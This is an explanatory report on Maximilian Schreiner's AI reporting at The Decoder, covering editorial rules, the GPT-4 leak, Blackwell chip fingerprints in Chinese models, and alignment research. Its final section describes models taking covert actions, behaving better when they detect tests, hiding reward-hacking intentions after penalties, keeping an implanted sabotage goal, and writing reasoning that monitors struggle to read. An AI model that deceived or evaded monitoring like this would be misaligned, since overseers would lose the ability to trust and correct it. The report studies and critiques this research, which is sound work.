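# Maximilian Schreiner's AI reporting and commentary at The Decoder

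## Who Maximilian Schreiner is and how The Decoder makes its articles

Maximilian Schreiner is the managing editor of The Decoder, a Germany-based news site about artificial intelligence that publishes in English and German. The Decoder's *Maximilian Schreiner* page, a profile and author archive, describes Schreiner as having covered AI for nearly a decade, with a background in philosophy and a standing interest in whether machines can think. Schreiner also contributes to heise KI PRO, a professional service that provides companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland with guides, webinars and newsletters about using AI.

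Much of this coverage concerns large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Some of these models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained numerical parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run or examine the model. In September 2025, The Decoder reported on one of them, VaultGemma, a small language model from Google DeepMind. Reporters and other outsiders can check some claims about an open-weight model by examining the model itself, but for a closed model they mostly depend on what the company discloses or what insiders leak.

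Most of what appears under Schreiner's name is news about models other people built, experiments they ran or stories they broke. So it's harder than it looks to tell what Schreiner thinks, and the way The Decoder produces its articles makes it even harder.

### From MIXED to The Decoder

Schreiner's earliest dated byline in The Decoder's research section is from 10 September 2018. Pieces from the next two years cover Facebook's poker-playing AI, a well-known AI researcher who quit the field over its potential for abuse, and a program that beat Air Force pilots in a simulated dogfight.

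The Decoder's 2018 article *The chatbot dilemma* asks whether a machine can be moral. Schreiner did original reporting for it, interviewing Oliver Bendel, who researches machine ethics in Switzerland, and trying out Bendel's Bestbot. This chatbot analyzes the user's typed text and, through a camera, the user's face. If the two don't match, it asks about the mismatch, and it can go as far as showing an emergency phone number. Readers can easily tell Bendel's opinions from Schreiner's. Bendel worries that a machine that seems moral can conceal an immoral one, because emotion recognition is so well suited to surveillance. Schreiner concludes that moral machines need moral developers. Schreiner also takes a dig at Google, whose Duplex phone agent had just caused an uproar by sounding human, writing that Google could have followed existing rules for such systems, but that this "would not have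 helped the show".

The article was almost certainly written in German first, since one picture caption in the English version still has the German original above it. It may well have first run on MIXED, a German online magazine about virtual and augmented reality. The magazine's staff wrote in *Mixed.de*, a self-description on the community site 1E9, that it had covered VR, AR and AI since early 2015. The Decoder now sells subscribers access to a "ten-year archive", which would go back to when MIXED was already covering AI.

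The Decoder and MIXED also shared staff. One member of The Decoder's team co-edited MIXED and the games site SPACE4GAMES. According to Erl in *About us*, Deep Content, The Decoder's publisher, still provides SPACE4GAMES's technical foundation, and Erl was earlier editor-in-chief of MIXED. This fits a move from MIXED to The Decoder, but Schreiner's own start at MIXED is inferred only from dates and shared staff.

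### The owner and the money

Deep Content is a digital media company and has been part of heise medien since January 2024, according to The Decoder's *About us*. heise medien is a large technology publisher. Its *Media with character* lists the computer magazines c't and iX and the news portal heise online among its titles. In an earlier, undated "about" text, The Decoder described its editorial team as not tied to individual companies, "a major publisher or the AI industry". The Decoder still claims editorial independence in the current text but has dropped that sentence, which no longer fits the site's ownership.

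None of this is evidence that heise medien interferes with the coverage, but the group does earn money when companies adopt generative AI. It sells AI training and consulting through KI PRO, along with access to its own AI writing tool. Schreiner covers the technology as a journalist and also contributes to KI PRO.

The Decoder's income comes from advertising, sponsored posts and readers. The Decoder's *Media Kit 2024* (2024), a brochure for advertisers, put the audience at 5.5 million page views a year, 3.5 million of them for the English edition, and priced sponsored posts at €999 to €2,999. Around the end of 2025 the site added a subscription. Matthias, Max and Jonathan (2025), in *Some notes on what's new*, told readers that some articles and the older archive would go behind a paywall, and that subscribers would get the site without ads. ("Max" is Schreiner, whose older profile on the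 site used the short name.)

The Decoder's documents on sponsored posts are not quite consistent. Under the current ethics rules, the paying company creates the content, either alone or in consultation with a senior editor, and The Decoder marks it as advertising. But the English brochure and its German counterpart, The Decoder's *Media-Kit 2024* (2024), show that some packages in 2024 included a text by The Decoder's own editorial team. The posts also appeared in the feed on equal footing with other articles. The practice may have changed since then, but either way, sponsored posts are not evidence of what anyone on the staff thinks.

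### The editorial rules

The Decoder's *Review and ethics guidelines* begin by stating that editors always go back to the original source and, where possible, check it against others. The original source is the paper, company statement or investigation on which an article rests. How much protection this gives depends on the kind of story. With a research paper, an editor can read the methods and look at the numbers. With a Bloomberg scoop, the editor can read Bloomberg's report but cannot question the people who talked to Bloomberg.

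That second situation is common, especially in briefs, which are news items of one to four paragraphs that usually summarise an announcement or another outlet's report. On a page of eight briefs that The Decoder published in September 2025, five relied on The Information, Bloomberg or Business Insider.

The Decoder's editors either clearly flag information that comes from unknown sources or rests on rumour, or leave it out. One of the September 2025 briefs, for example, covered Tencent's hiring of the researcher Shunyu Yao from OpenAI. The writer credited the news to Bloomberg, which cited people familiar with the matter. The writer also described a pay figure of more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million) as speculation in Chinese media, and noted that Tencent had dismissed it as a rumour and that neither OpenAI nor Yao had commented. A stricter editor would have cut the figure, but readers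 can at least see how little evidence supports it.

The Decoder promises to label all opinion pieces "commentary" to distinguish them from news reports. This is the most useful rule for anyone who wants to know what Schreiner believes, though news items can still contain judgements. An item in Schreiner's archive about Jensen Huang's resignation as head of Nvidia includes the assessment that replacing Huang will be difficult because the company "was built entirely around him". The item has no commentary label and no named source for this assessment, which could be Schreiner's own or could come from the newspaper reports that the item summarises.

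When editors find an error, they correct the passage and add a note to the article. In serious cases, they may publish a separate correction. They also promise to disclose free samples and event invitations from companies.

### AI drafts and the volume of output

According to the same guidelines, an AI system sometimes writes the first draft and an editor reworks it. At other times, the editor writes the piece and uses AI to help with the editing. The staff also use AI to find background in their own archive, work through long documents and transcripts, and translate. People review, revise and fact-check every piece before it is published.

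The rules require a label on AI-generated images but not on AI-generated text, because The Decoder believes readers should care only whether an article is useful. In exchange, the person whose name is on the article answers for everything in it. "So we don't have AI mistakes at THE DECODER, just human ones," the editors write. This accountability rule is clear and stricter than blaming the software, but without labels on text, an outsider can't tell which of Schreiner's articles started as a machine draft.

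In *Das bringt generative KI wirklich* ("What generative AI really delivers"), slides for a heise KI PRO webinar in January 2025, Scheurenbrand and Danneberg reported that The Decoder produces 240 articles and translations a month this way. The same slide lists 3.5 permanent editors and one freelancer, but they work across both The Decoder and MIXED, which accounted for another 218 pieces. Together, that is 458 pieces a month for 4.5 people, or roughly 100 each.

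That comes to about five pieces per person per working day, or a little over an hour and a half for each, including fact-checking. Translations presumably take less time, which leaves more for original articles. They also inflate the count, since 240 pieces would be only 120 stories if every Decoder story appeared in both languages. The ratio also describes only one period. MIXED closed in June 2025, and the current team page lists twelve people, at least two of them freelancers, although Matthias and colleagues still called themselves "a tiny team" at the end of that year.

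The slides were also partly a sales pitch, and their estimates of time saved are less trustworthy than their counts of articles. Scheurenbrand and Danneberg reported 11,500 prompts and 2,875 hours saved in a year for the whole heise group. That is exactly fifteen minutes per prompt, which looks much more like an assumed rate than a measured one.

The brochure's 5.5 million yearly page views, spread over 240 pieces a month, come to fewer than 2,000 views per piece, even if none went to the home page or old articles. A site with that little traffic per story can't spend days on many of them.

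### What a byline is evidence of

Schreiner's byline means that he is responsible for the article, but he may not have written every sentence, since a draft may have come from a machine and the English may be a translation. The byline is even less a sign that he agrees with the researcher or company in the story.

Three people signed the note about the redesigned website. Partway through, one of them writes "My hunch is" and predicts a market for human curation combined with AI. The text doesn't show which of them this is, so it would be careless to quote the prediction as Schreiner's.

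Ordinary news reports are weak evidence of Schreiner's opinions. Signed commentary is much better evidence, as are first-person passages like those in the 2018 chatbot article and anything Schreiner has said in an interview or podcast. News reports are decent evidence of what Schreiner thinks is worth covering and how carefully Schreiner handles sources, though a managing editor on a small team will sometimes write up whatever needs covering that day.

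On 22 November 2026, the front page of Schreiner's author archive held eight items, which illustrate his ordinary output.

| Item | Subject | Origin of the news |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips behind Chinese models | Chinese AI labs | Research by a former OpenAI employee |
| Anthropic's stock market listing | Business | Bloomberg report |
| Meta's Muse agent phones businesses | Product | Company announcement |
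| OpenAI's Daybreak security tools | Product | Company announcement |
| Why AI reasoning is getting harder to monitor | Safety research | OpenAI study |
| Jensen Huang resigns from Nvidia | Business | Company statement, plus two newspapers' reports |
| ElevenLabs' speech recognition models | Product | Company announcement, plus outside benchmarks |
| US firms sell training data to Chinese labs | Chinese AI labs | ChinaTalk investigation |

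Three of the eight items cover products, two cover business, two cover what Chinese labs buy or use, and one covers safety research. Four originated with companies, two with research and two with other outlets. The company count includes the Huang item because Nvidia's statement announced the resignation, but the item could also count under other outlets because the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times had uncovered the story behind it. That would leave three items from companies and three from other outlets. All eight start from someone else's announcement, study or scoop, and none is labeled as commentary.

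The articles still draw on the writer's memory in places. The Muse item compares Meta's calling agent with Google Duplex, which Schreiner had criticised in the chatbot article eight years earlier.

Eight items from one page are a very small, unrepresentative sample of Schreiner's work, which has dated bylines going back to September 2018. The mix of topics also changes with the news. In January 2025, The Decoder's *Maximilian Schreiner* page included briefs on Apple pausing its AI news summaries, a set of Nvidia safety tools and a small open-source voice model, none of them about Chinese labs.

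## Reporting what companies do not disclose: GPT-4's design and the chips behind Chinese models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but kept its size and design secret. On 28 June, Schreiner reported what outsiders believed about them in The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), and a long update appeared at the top of the page on 11 July. The author note under an older copy at The Decoder identifies the writer as "Max", the managing editor. The figures are now of historical interest, since OpenAI planned to drop the model from ChatGPT in April 2025, but they are a good test of how Schreiner reports on information a company keeps secret.

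### Two accounts of GPT-4

The June article starts with a claim by George Hotz, who founded the self-driving startup Comma.ai and was the first to crack the iPhone. Hotz said GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, linked in a "mixture of experts".

In a mixture of experts, some parts of the network exist in several parallel versions, called experts. A small gating network scores the experts for each piece of input and sends the input to the few with the highest scores. If it selects experts 3 and 7, the output is g3·E3(x) + g7·E7(x), where x is the input, E3(x) and E7(x) are the two experts' results, and g3 and g7 are weights set by the gating network. The other experts are not used for that input, so a developer can make the model much larger without greatly increasing the computation needed to produce each word.

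Hotz's numbers put GPT-4 at 1.76 trillion parameters (8 × 220 billion). The July update gives a different design, reported by the research firm SemiAnalysis, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of them active at a time. The experts total 1.776 trillion parameters, and the parts of the network that all inputs share bring that to about 1.8 trillion. By either account, GPT-4 is about ten times as large as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

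The accounts agree on size but not on structure, with eight experts in one design and sixteen in the other. The update doesn't mention this difference and presents the SemiAnalysis details as "confirming most of the already known information" from people like Hotz.

Both versions could come from the same facts. Two active experts of 111 billion parameters each total 222 billion, almost exactly Hotz's figure for a single expert. Someone who had heard that GPT-4 uses about 220 billion of its 1.76 trillion parameters at a time could easily have divided the total by 220 billion and concluded that there were eight models. This is only a guess, but if it's right, Hotz was repeating a garbled version of what SemiAnalysis later published, and the matching totals aren't a second confirmation.

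Schreiner's article described a mixture of experts as a combination of different models and suggested that different teams at OpenAI might have worked on different parts, which would explain how the company could develop GPT-4's image abilities separately. But in language models such as Google's Switch Transformer, Schreiner's example, the experts are blocks inside the layers of one network, and developers train them together with the gate, so separate teams couldn't easily have built one expert each. The update gives a simpler explanation for the image abilities, saying that OpenAI added a vision encoder on top and fine-tuned it with about 2 trillion more tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

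### Who had heard what

Schreiner discussed the evidence under the subheading "No statement from OpenAI, but the rumors are credible". His reason was that other AI experts had called Hotz's information very likely true. The expert quoted in the article, Soumith Chintala, a founder of the machine learning software PyTorch, was more cautious and wrote only "i might have heard the same". Chintala also guessed that information like this gets "passed around". If he and Hotz both got it from the same OpenAI engineer, or from two people who had talked to that engineer, there is still only one source. So although Chintala's reply is decent evidence that Hotz hadn't invented the story, it's weak evidence that the story was true.

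The SemiAnalysis report, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), doesn't remove this doubt. Patel and Wong say their information came "from many sources", and Hotz's source could be one of them.

Outsiders can check one of Patel and Wong's arguments. For each token, a chip has to load from memory every parameter the model uses. They calculate that even eight of Nvidia's H100 chips couldn't run a dense trillion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token, at 33 tokens per second, the speed they think the fastest readers need. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on the older A100. So if GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters, it must leave most of them unused for each token.

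The reasoning is good, but it depends heavily on the "if". By the same calculation, a dense model with fewer than about 300 billion parameters could keep up on H100s, so GPT-4's speed is weak evidence of its size. Readers still have to trust the unnamed sources for that. The update at The Decoder lists the conclusions without this argument.

The word "leaked" in the headline suggests that documents came out of OpenAI, which would be stronger evidence than any of this. The update explains that the leaked material was SemiAnalysis's paid report, whose details appeared on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The June text is more careful, though not consistently. It states that GPT-4 "is said to be based on" a mixture of experts "and has 1.76 trillion parameters", hedging the design but not the number. Most of the July list has no hedge. The word "speculation" appears only for the idea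 that OpenAI also trained the model on Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and textbooks.

### What GPT-4 cost

One of the unhedged figures is a training cost of about $63 million, which looks calculated rather than taken from a bill. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so 222 billion active parameters and the 13 trillion tokens reported in the update imply about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second. At 35% of that rate, training would take about 44 million chip-hours, and $63 million works out to $1.43 per chip-hour, a believable rental price for 2023.

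So the cost is consistent with the other figures, but SemiAnalysis probably derived it from them. If so, the cost isn't additional evidence that those figures are right.

A 2025 brief at The Decoder says Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had indicated that GPT-4 cost over $100 million "to develop". This figure and the $63 million estimate could both be right. The $63 million would pay for the computing time of one training run, while development can also include failed runs, smaller test models, data, salaries, and the fine-tuning and testing that come after the main run. These could plausibly have cost another $37 million or more. But Altman's figure doesn't confirm the lower one, because it would fit a training run of $30 million or $90 million just as well.

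### Nvidia chips in Chinese models

Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect GPT-4 to count its experts, but Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models. In November 2026, Schreiner covered a researcher who had used those weights to find out which chips the labs had.

US export controls make the question sensitive. In October 2022, the United States banned the export to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. President Trump loosened the restrictions slightly in December 2025, when he decided to let Chinese firms buy the H200, a chip from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, but shipments were still stalled when Deccan Herald published *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. Exporting the newer Blackwell chips to China still requires a licence.

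Accusations that Chinese labs use Blackwell chips anyway had been around for about a year. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six unnamed people who said DeepSeek had several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, dealers had allegedly taken servers apart in Southeast Asia and rebuilt them in China. Nvidia rejected the claims as "far-fetched", Alleyne (2025) reported in *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*.

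A US official told Reuters that DeepSeek's chips were probably in Inner Mongolia and that the lab would probably remove the technical traces of them before releasing its next model, The Decoder reported in *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. In July 2026, the US government made a similar accusation against another lab, Moonshot AI. Officials said that Moonshot had both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds, according to Ferreira (2026) in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

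All of this came from officials and anonymous sources. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, looked for physical evidence and published the results with Unemployment Labs on 12 November 2026 as *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

DePue's method uses the random numbers that developers fill a model with before training. A program computes these numbers from a starting value called the seed. The chip's cores share this work, so the arrangement of the numbers depends partly on how many cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced those traces. Two of the Chinese models matched Nvidia Blackwell chips with 148 cores (the B200 or B300), and four matched Blackwell chips with 152 (the GB200 or GB300).

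With so many attempts, some wrong combinations will look good by luck. DePue expects the best of these to reach about 8 sigma (standard deviations from the average chance result). The six Chinese models' best matches scored far higher, from 49 sigma for the weakest to 1,385 for the strongest, which rules out luck. The only alternative DePue identified is specially configured AMD hardware, which the US also restricts. DePue excluded it for one model and considers it very unlikely for the other five.

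| Lab | Hopper match | First full Blackwell match | Estimated Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1,000–1,500 and 2,000–2,500 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2,000–3,000 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | 500–600 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 1,100–1,650 |

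The sixth model, Kimi K3.1-Pro, has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may just be a further-trained version of it. This explains why the headline in Schreiner's author archive mentions six models while the text below it mentions five training runs. The newest readable models from five other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, still matched Hopper.

DePue also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its results matched every disclosure. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, an audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform, suggests that such disclosures are rare, which makes the method useful.

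### What the fingerprints leave open

The fingerprint identifies the chip on which a developer filled the model with its initial random numbers, but a lab could in principle train the model on another chip. DePue writes that the evidence supports the assumption that labs used the same type of chip for both steps "without proving" it. The 24 known cases make this assumption look reasonable. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code has Hopper-era weights and a small part that matches Blackwell, so a single model can contain traces of two chip generations.

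Even if the labs used these chips, they may not have broken the law. DePue explicitly doesn't claim to know where the chips were, how the labs got access to them, or whether anyone violated export controls. Chinese companies could legally rent chips in foreign-owned data centres abroad under the rules described in Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*. Smuggling also seems to happen. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about half a year. That is far fewer than the thousands in DePue's estimates, but it covers only one of the three supply routes the group identified.

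In the short text in The Decoder's archive, Schreiner writes that DePue claims to have the first technical evidence that the four labs are using Blackwell "despite US export controls". Many readers will take "despite" to mean that the labs broke the rules. DePue's first sentence also uses "despite", so Schreiner reproduced the claim fairly, but his short text omits the caveat about legality at the end of DePue's summary.

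The short text also gives, without a range, DePue's estimate that the hardware behind the five runs cost more than half a billion dollars. To calculate how many chips each run needed, DePue used the same rule of six operations per parameter per token and assumed that the chips ran at 35% of their maximum speed for about two to three months. For DeepSeek-V3, this method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek had disclosed 2,048. DePue then priced each Blackwell chip at $70,000, based on a newspaper report about 36,000 of them in Malaysia for the Chinese company ByteDance.

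The best estimates in the table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips, or roughly $460 million to $650 million. DePue's wider ranges add up to between 2,600 and 27,000 chips, or about $180 million to $1.9 billion, but the total would reach either extreme only if every estimate were off in the same direction. "More than half a billion" is a fair but rough middle value for the price of buying the chips. A lab that rented them would have paid a different amount.

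### American training data

In the same month, Schreiner covered another American contribution to Chinese models, environments for reinforcement learning (RL). In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and gets feedback on the results. Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI sell the environments, which might simulate a software engineer's workplace. According to the headline, American brokers' sales of these environments to Chinese labs amount to half a billion dollars.

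That is almost certainly wrong. The text underneath refers to $500 million worth of "AI training data", a much broader category, and credits an investigation by the newsletter ChinaTalk. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) traces the figure to Forbes instead. Two entrepreneurs told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It's an estimate of what the six largest Chinese labs spend each year on American data-labelling services of all kinds, and Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments. A Lawfare article that argues for restricting such sales also describes the $500 million as spending on US data companies in general.

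Schreiner writes that at least nine firms were involved. ChinaTalk named nine, but its evidence varied by firm and didn't establish that all of them sold RL environments. It had more specific evidence about Mercor, including data indicating that the company had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Mercor has also published a guide about training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,928 tasks, which raised the model's first-try success rate on a separate test from 16% to 27%. But the guide doesn't identify Alibaba as a customer, and since Qwen is an open-weight model, Mercor could have trained it without Alibaba's involvement.

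The item's most provocative claim is that the Chinese labs get the same environments that the vendors had built for OpenAI or Anthropic. ChinaTalk, as relayed by EconoTimes, makes the weaker claim that vendors may adapt or reuse environments. Mercor's chief has rejected accusations of helping to copy the two companies' models, as Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* ("AI market billionaires fall out over Mercor"). The trade itself does exist, and Mercor plans to open an office in Asia partly to win more Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

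### How sure readers should be

The Decoder's editors promise to flag rumours clearly, and Schreiner mostly does this in the text. The headlines do so less reliably, and their caution doesn't match the strength of the evidence. DePue's analysis is by far the best supported of the three stories, yet it has the most careful headline, in which a former OpenAI researcher "says he found" Blackwell fingerprints in six models. That wording describes the source and keeps to what DePue detected. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using ...* is also hedged, but it calls the chips "banned" and goes straight from the fingerprints to a claim about training.

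The GPT-4 and training-data headlines contain no hedge and name no source. A reader who sees only those two headlines will be more confident in a rumour and a mislabelled estimate than in a forensic result.

Attributing a claim to a source doesn't show readers whether the claim can be checked. Nobody could check Hotz's account without access to OpenAI, but anyone with enough skill and computing power can download the Chinese models and repeat DePue's search. Schreiner indicates this in his short text on DePue by stating that the signatures come "directly from published model weights". The GPT-4 article would have been better if it had stated just as plainly that everyone quoted in it might have heard the story from the same person.

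## Reporting alignment research: deception tests and the visibility of AI reasoning

Safety research should be easier for The Decoder to cover than GPT-4's secret design, because researchers publish their methods and editors can check the original source, as the site's rules require. But the results are hard to interpret, because a model that rarely deceives anyone in a test may be honest or may have detected that it was being tested.

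The Decoder faced this problem in a 2025 article about training models not to deceive. The article doesn't carry Schreiner's byline, so it is evidence about the site he manages, not about his own writing. He is credited with a November 2026 article on why AI reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

### Alignment, scheming and chains of thought

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, defined scheming as an AI covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, the researchers compared a scheming AI to a broker who breaks the rules and hides the evidence. Such a broker can look more compliant than an honest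 one who accepts lower profits.

Scheming is hard to train away. If developers penalise a model whenever they catch it deceiving them, they will see less deception whether the model becomes honest or just gets caught less often.

One way to tell the difference is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before giving an answer. Whether or not that text counts as thinking, it can reveal a plan that the answer doesn't. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the chain of thought can work far better than watching only actions and outputs.

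The Decoder described an early example in *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*. A model in training sometimes wrote "Let's hack" before cheating on a task, and another model, GPT-4o, could catch this by reading its reasoning. But when the researchers penalised the "bad thoughts", the model stopped revealing its intentions and kept misbehaving. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations called the ability to read models' reasoning a "fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

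### The study of training against scheming

In their study, published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research counted "covert actions" as a proxy for scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. The researchers found behavior of this kind in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but they didn't claim to have caught a model in full-blown scheming.

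A model can act covertly without any long-term plan. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* explains that models may do so inconsistently, because of a goal they were given or a simple preference they acquired in training.

The researchers then tried to train this behaviour out of o3 and o4-mini with "deliberative alignment", a method OpenAI was already using. They wrote rules, including "no covert actions", and trained the models to reason explicitly about them and follow them. The training combined imitation of good examples with reinforcement learning. It also included examples meant to stop the models from becoming so cautious that they refused ordinary requests.

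The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure ...* reported that the evaluation covered 26 test setups with more than 180 environments, many very different from the training material. Covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The environments simulated risky future situations, so these rates don't measure how often the models deceive people in ordinary use.

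In some of the remaining failures, the model cited the rules correctly and broke them anyway. In others, it misquoted the rules to justify what it did, and occasionally claimed that a goal required deception.

### Why test awareness weakens the result

The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the training made these remarks more explicit. So the researchers edited the reasoning and found that covert actions became more common when they removed the remarks and less common when they added them.

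In a hypothetical case, a trained model recognises 80% of tests and never acts covertly in those, but acts covertly in 2% of the rest. Its measured rate of covert action would be 0.2 × 2% = 0.4%, the same as o3's, but its rate in real work, where it suspected no test, would be 2%. If it recognised 95% of tests, the same measured rate would imply 8% in real work.

The thirtyfold drop is good evidence that the training changed the models' behaviour in tests, but it is much weaker evidence about their behaviour elsewhere, because nobody knows which numbers are right.

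Two further experiments give more reason for caution. In one, the researchers implanted in a model the secret goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5", then gave it the anti-scheming training. The sabotage mostly stopped, but some prompts could bring it back. In the other, they trained a model for safety and then purely for performance. It became more deceptive again and referred to the rules less often.

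### How The Decoder worded it

The Decoder reported all of these limits, which many news articles on the study would not do, but there are problems in the sentences that make the strongest claims.

The box of key points at the top says the researchers "proved" that test awareness was causally linked to less scheming. The body of the article says only that awareness "seems causally tied" to the results, which is closer to the "causal evidence" claimed in the study's abstract. Editing the model's reasoning is a real experiment, so "causal" is fair, but "proved" is too strong because the edits could have affected the model in other ways and don't show how much of the overall drop came from test awareness. "Scheming" is also the wrong word for what the researchers counted.

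The article also suggests that the improvement may be due "less to genuine safety alignment" and more to test-taking behaviour. In the abstract, the researchers conclude only that they can't rule out awareness as an explanation for at least part of the drop. "At least part" could mean a tenth or nearly all of it, whereas the article suggests that awareness may explain most of it.

The headline is even further from the study. Most of the research was about whether a kind of training works, but the headline is a warning that monitoring may soon no longer ensure "genuine AI alignment". Monitoring never ensured that, because reading a model's reasoning helps people catch misbehaviour, but finding none doesn't make the model aligned.

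There was good material behind the headline, though. The models' reasoning contained odd words such as "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" far more often than ordinary web text does. Some had fairly stable meanings ("watchers" often meant human overseers), but the meanings of others shifted, and phrases like "disclaim illusions" are almost unreadable. Sometimes a model worked out the right action in its reasoning and then did something else.

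According to the article, it therefore becomes "impossible to tell" whether a model is following the rules if its reasoning stops reflecting how it decides. That is an overstatement, because researchers can also check what a model does and examine its internal activity. The phrase "fragile opportunity" at the end of the article comes from the separate paper by Korbak and colleagues, but the article credits it only to "researchers", so many readers will assume it comes from the study.

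### What makes reasoning harder to monitor

By late 2026 the worry about unreadable reasoning had become much more concrete. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

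Schreiner's article covers OpenAI's attempt to explain the decline. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) uses two proxies for monitorability rather than measuring it directly.

One is how well a model can solve problems without writing out any reasoning. The more it can solve this way, the less reasoning it has to write down for a monitor to read. The other is controllability, or how well a model can shape its written reasoning when told to. If a model can't do this even on request, people have more reason to trust what it writes.

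The researchers examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models affect these proxies. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and researchers often measure its success by perplexity, which is exp(−average log p), where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

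Models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing it down. Some architectural changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and model-generated text could increase controllability.

The finding about reinforcement learning is a little surprising, because in March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had reported that controllability was low and fell with more reinforcement learning. Both results can be true if the effect depends on the tasks and rewards, but they make it risky to attribute it to reinforcement learning in general.

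Wang and colleagues call their proxies imperfect. A model may write out its reasoning even when it could solve the problem silently, and it may never shape its reasoning unless asked, even if it can. They still conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

### "Hiding their thoughts"

Schreiner's headline in The Decoder's archive says OpenAI's data suggests that frontier models "are hiding their thoughts" because developers optimise for capability and compute. The summary under it adds that the reasoning of models like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is "increasingly evading oversight".

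"Hiding" is the wrong word for most of what OpenAI measured. A model that answers without written reasoning isn't necessarily hiding anything, just as someone who multiplies 12 by 15 in their head isn't hiding the working. Controllability is closer to hiding, but OpenAI measured whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning, not whether they chose to conceal it.

OpenAI's own description of Astra is more careful. According to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the system card, a report published with the model, says that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Astra may be concealing more, or it may be writing down less of what it works out, and the measurement alone can't show which.

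In Schreiner's defence, the second half of the headline attributes the change to what developers optimise for, which is much closer to the study than a story about models that want to deceive people. The headline also uses "suggests" and names OpenAI as the source of the data, so it's better hedged than those on GPT-4 and the sale of training data. A more accurate version would have said that models "need to write down less of their reasoning".

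The "four training steps" in Schreiner's summary roughly match the four influences OpenAI studied, although architecture is a design choice rather than a training step. The summary departs further from the research when it says these steps "drive the erosion" of oversight. OpenAI found effects on the proxies and inferred the effect on oversight, but the summary repeats the inference without the warning that the proxies are imperfect.

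### Is the loss of transparency a choice?

Schreiner ends the summary with the interpretation that the decline is "not a law of nature but also reflects tradeoffs" involving the models' capabilities and cost.

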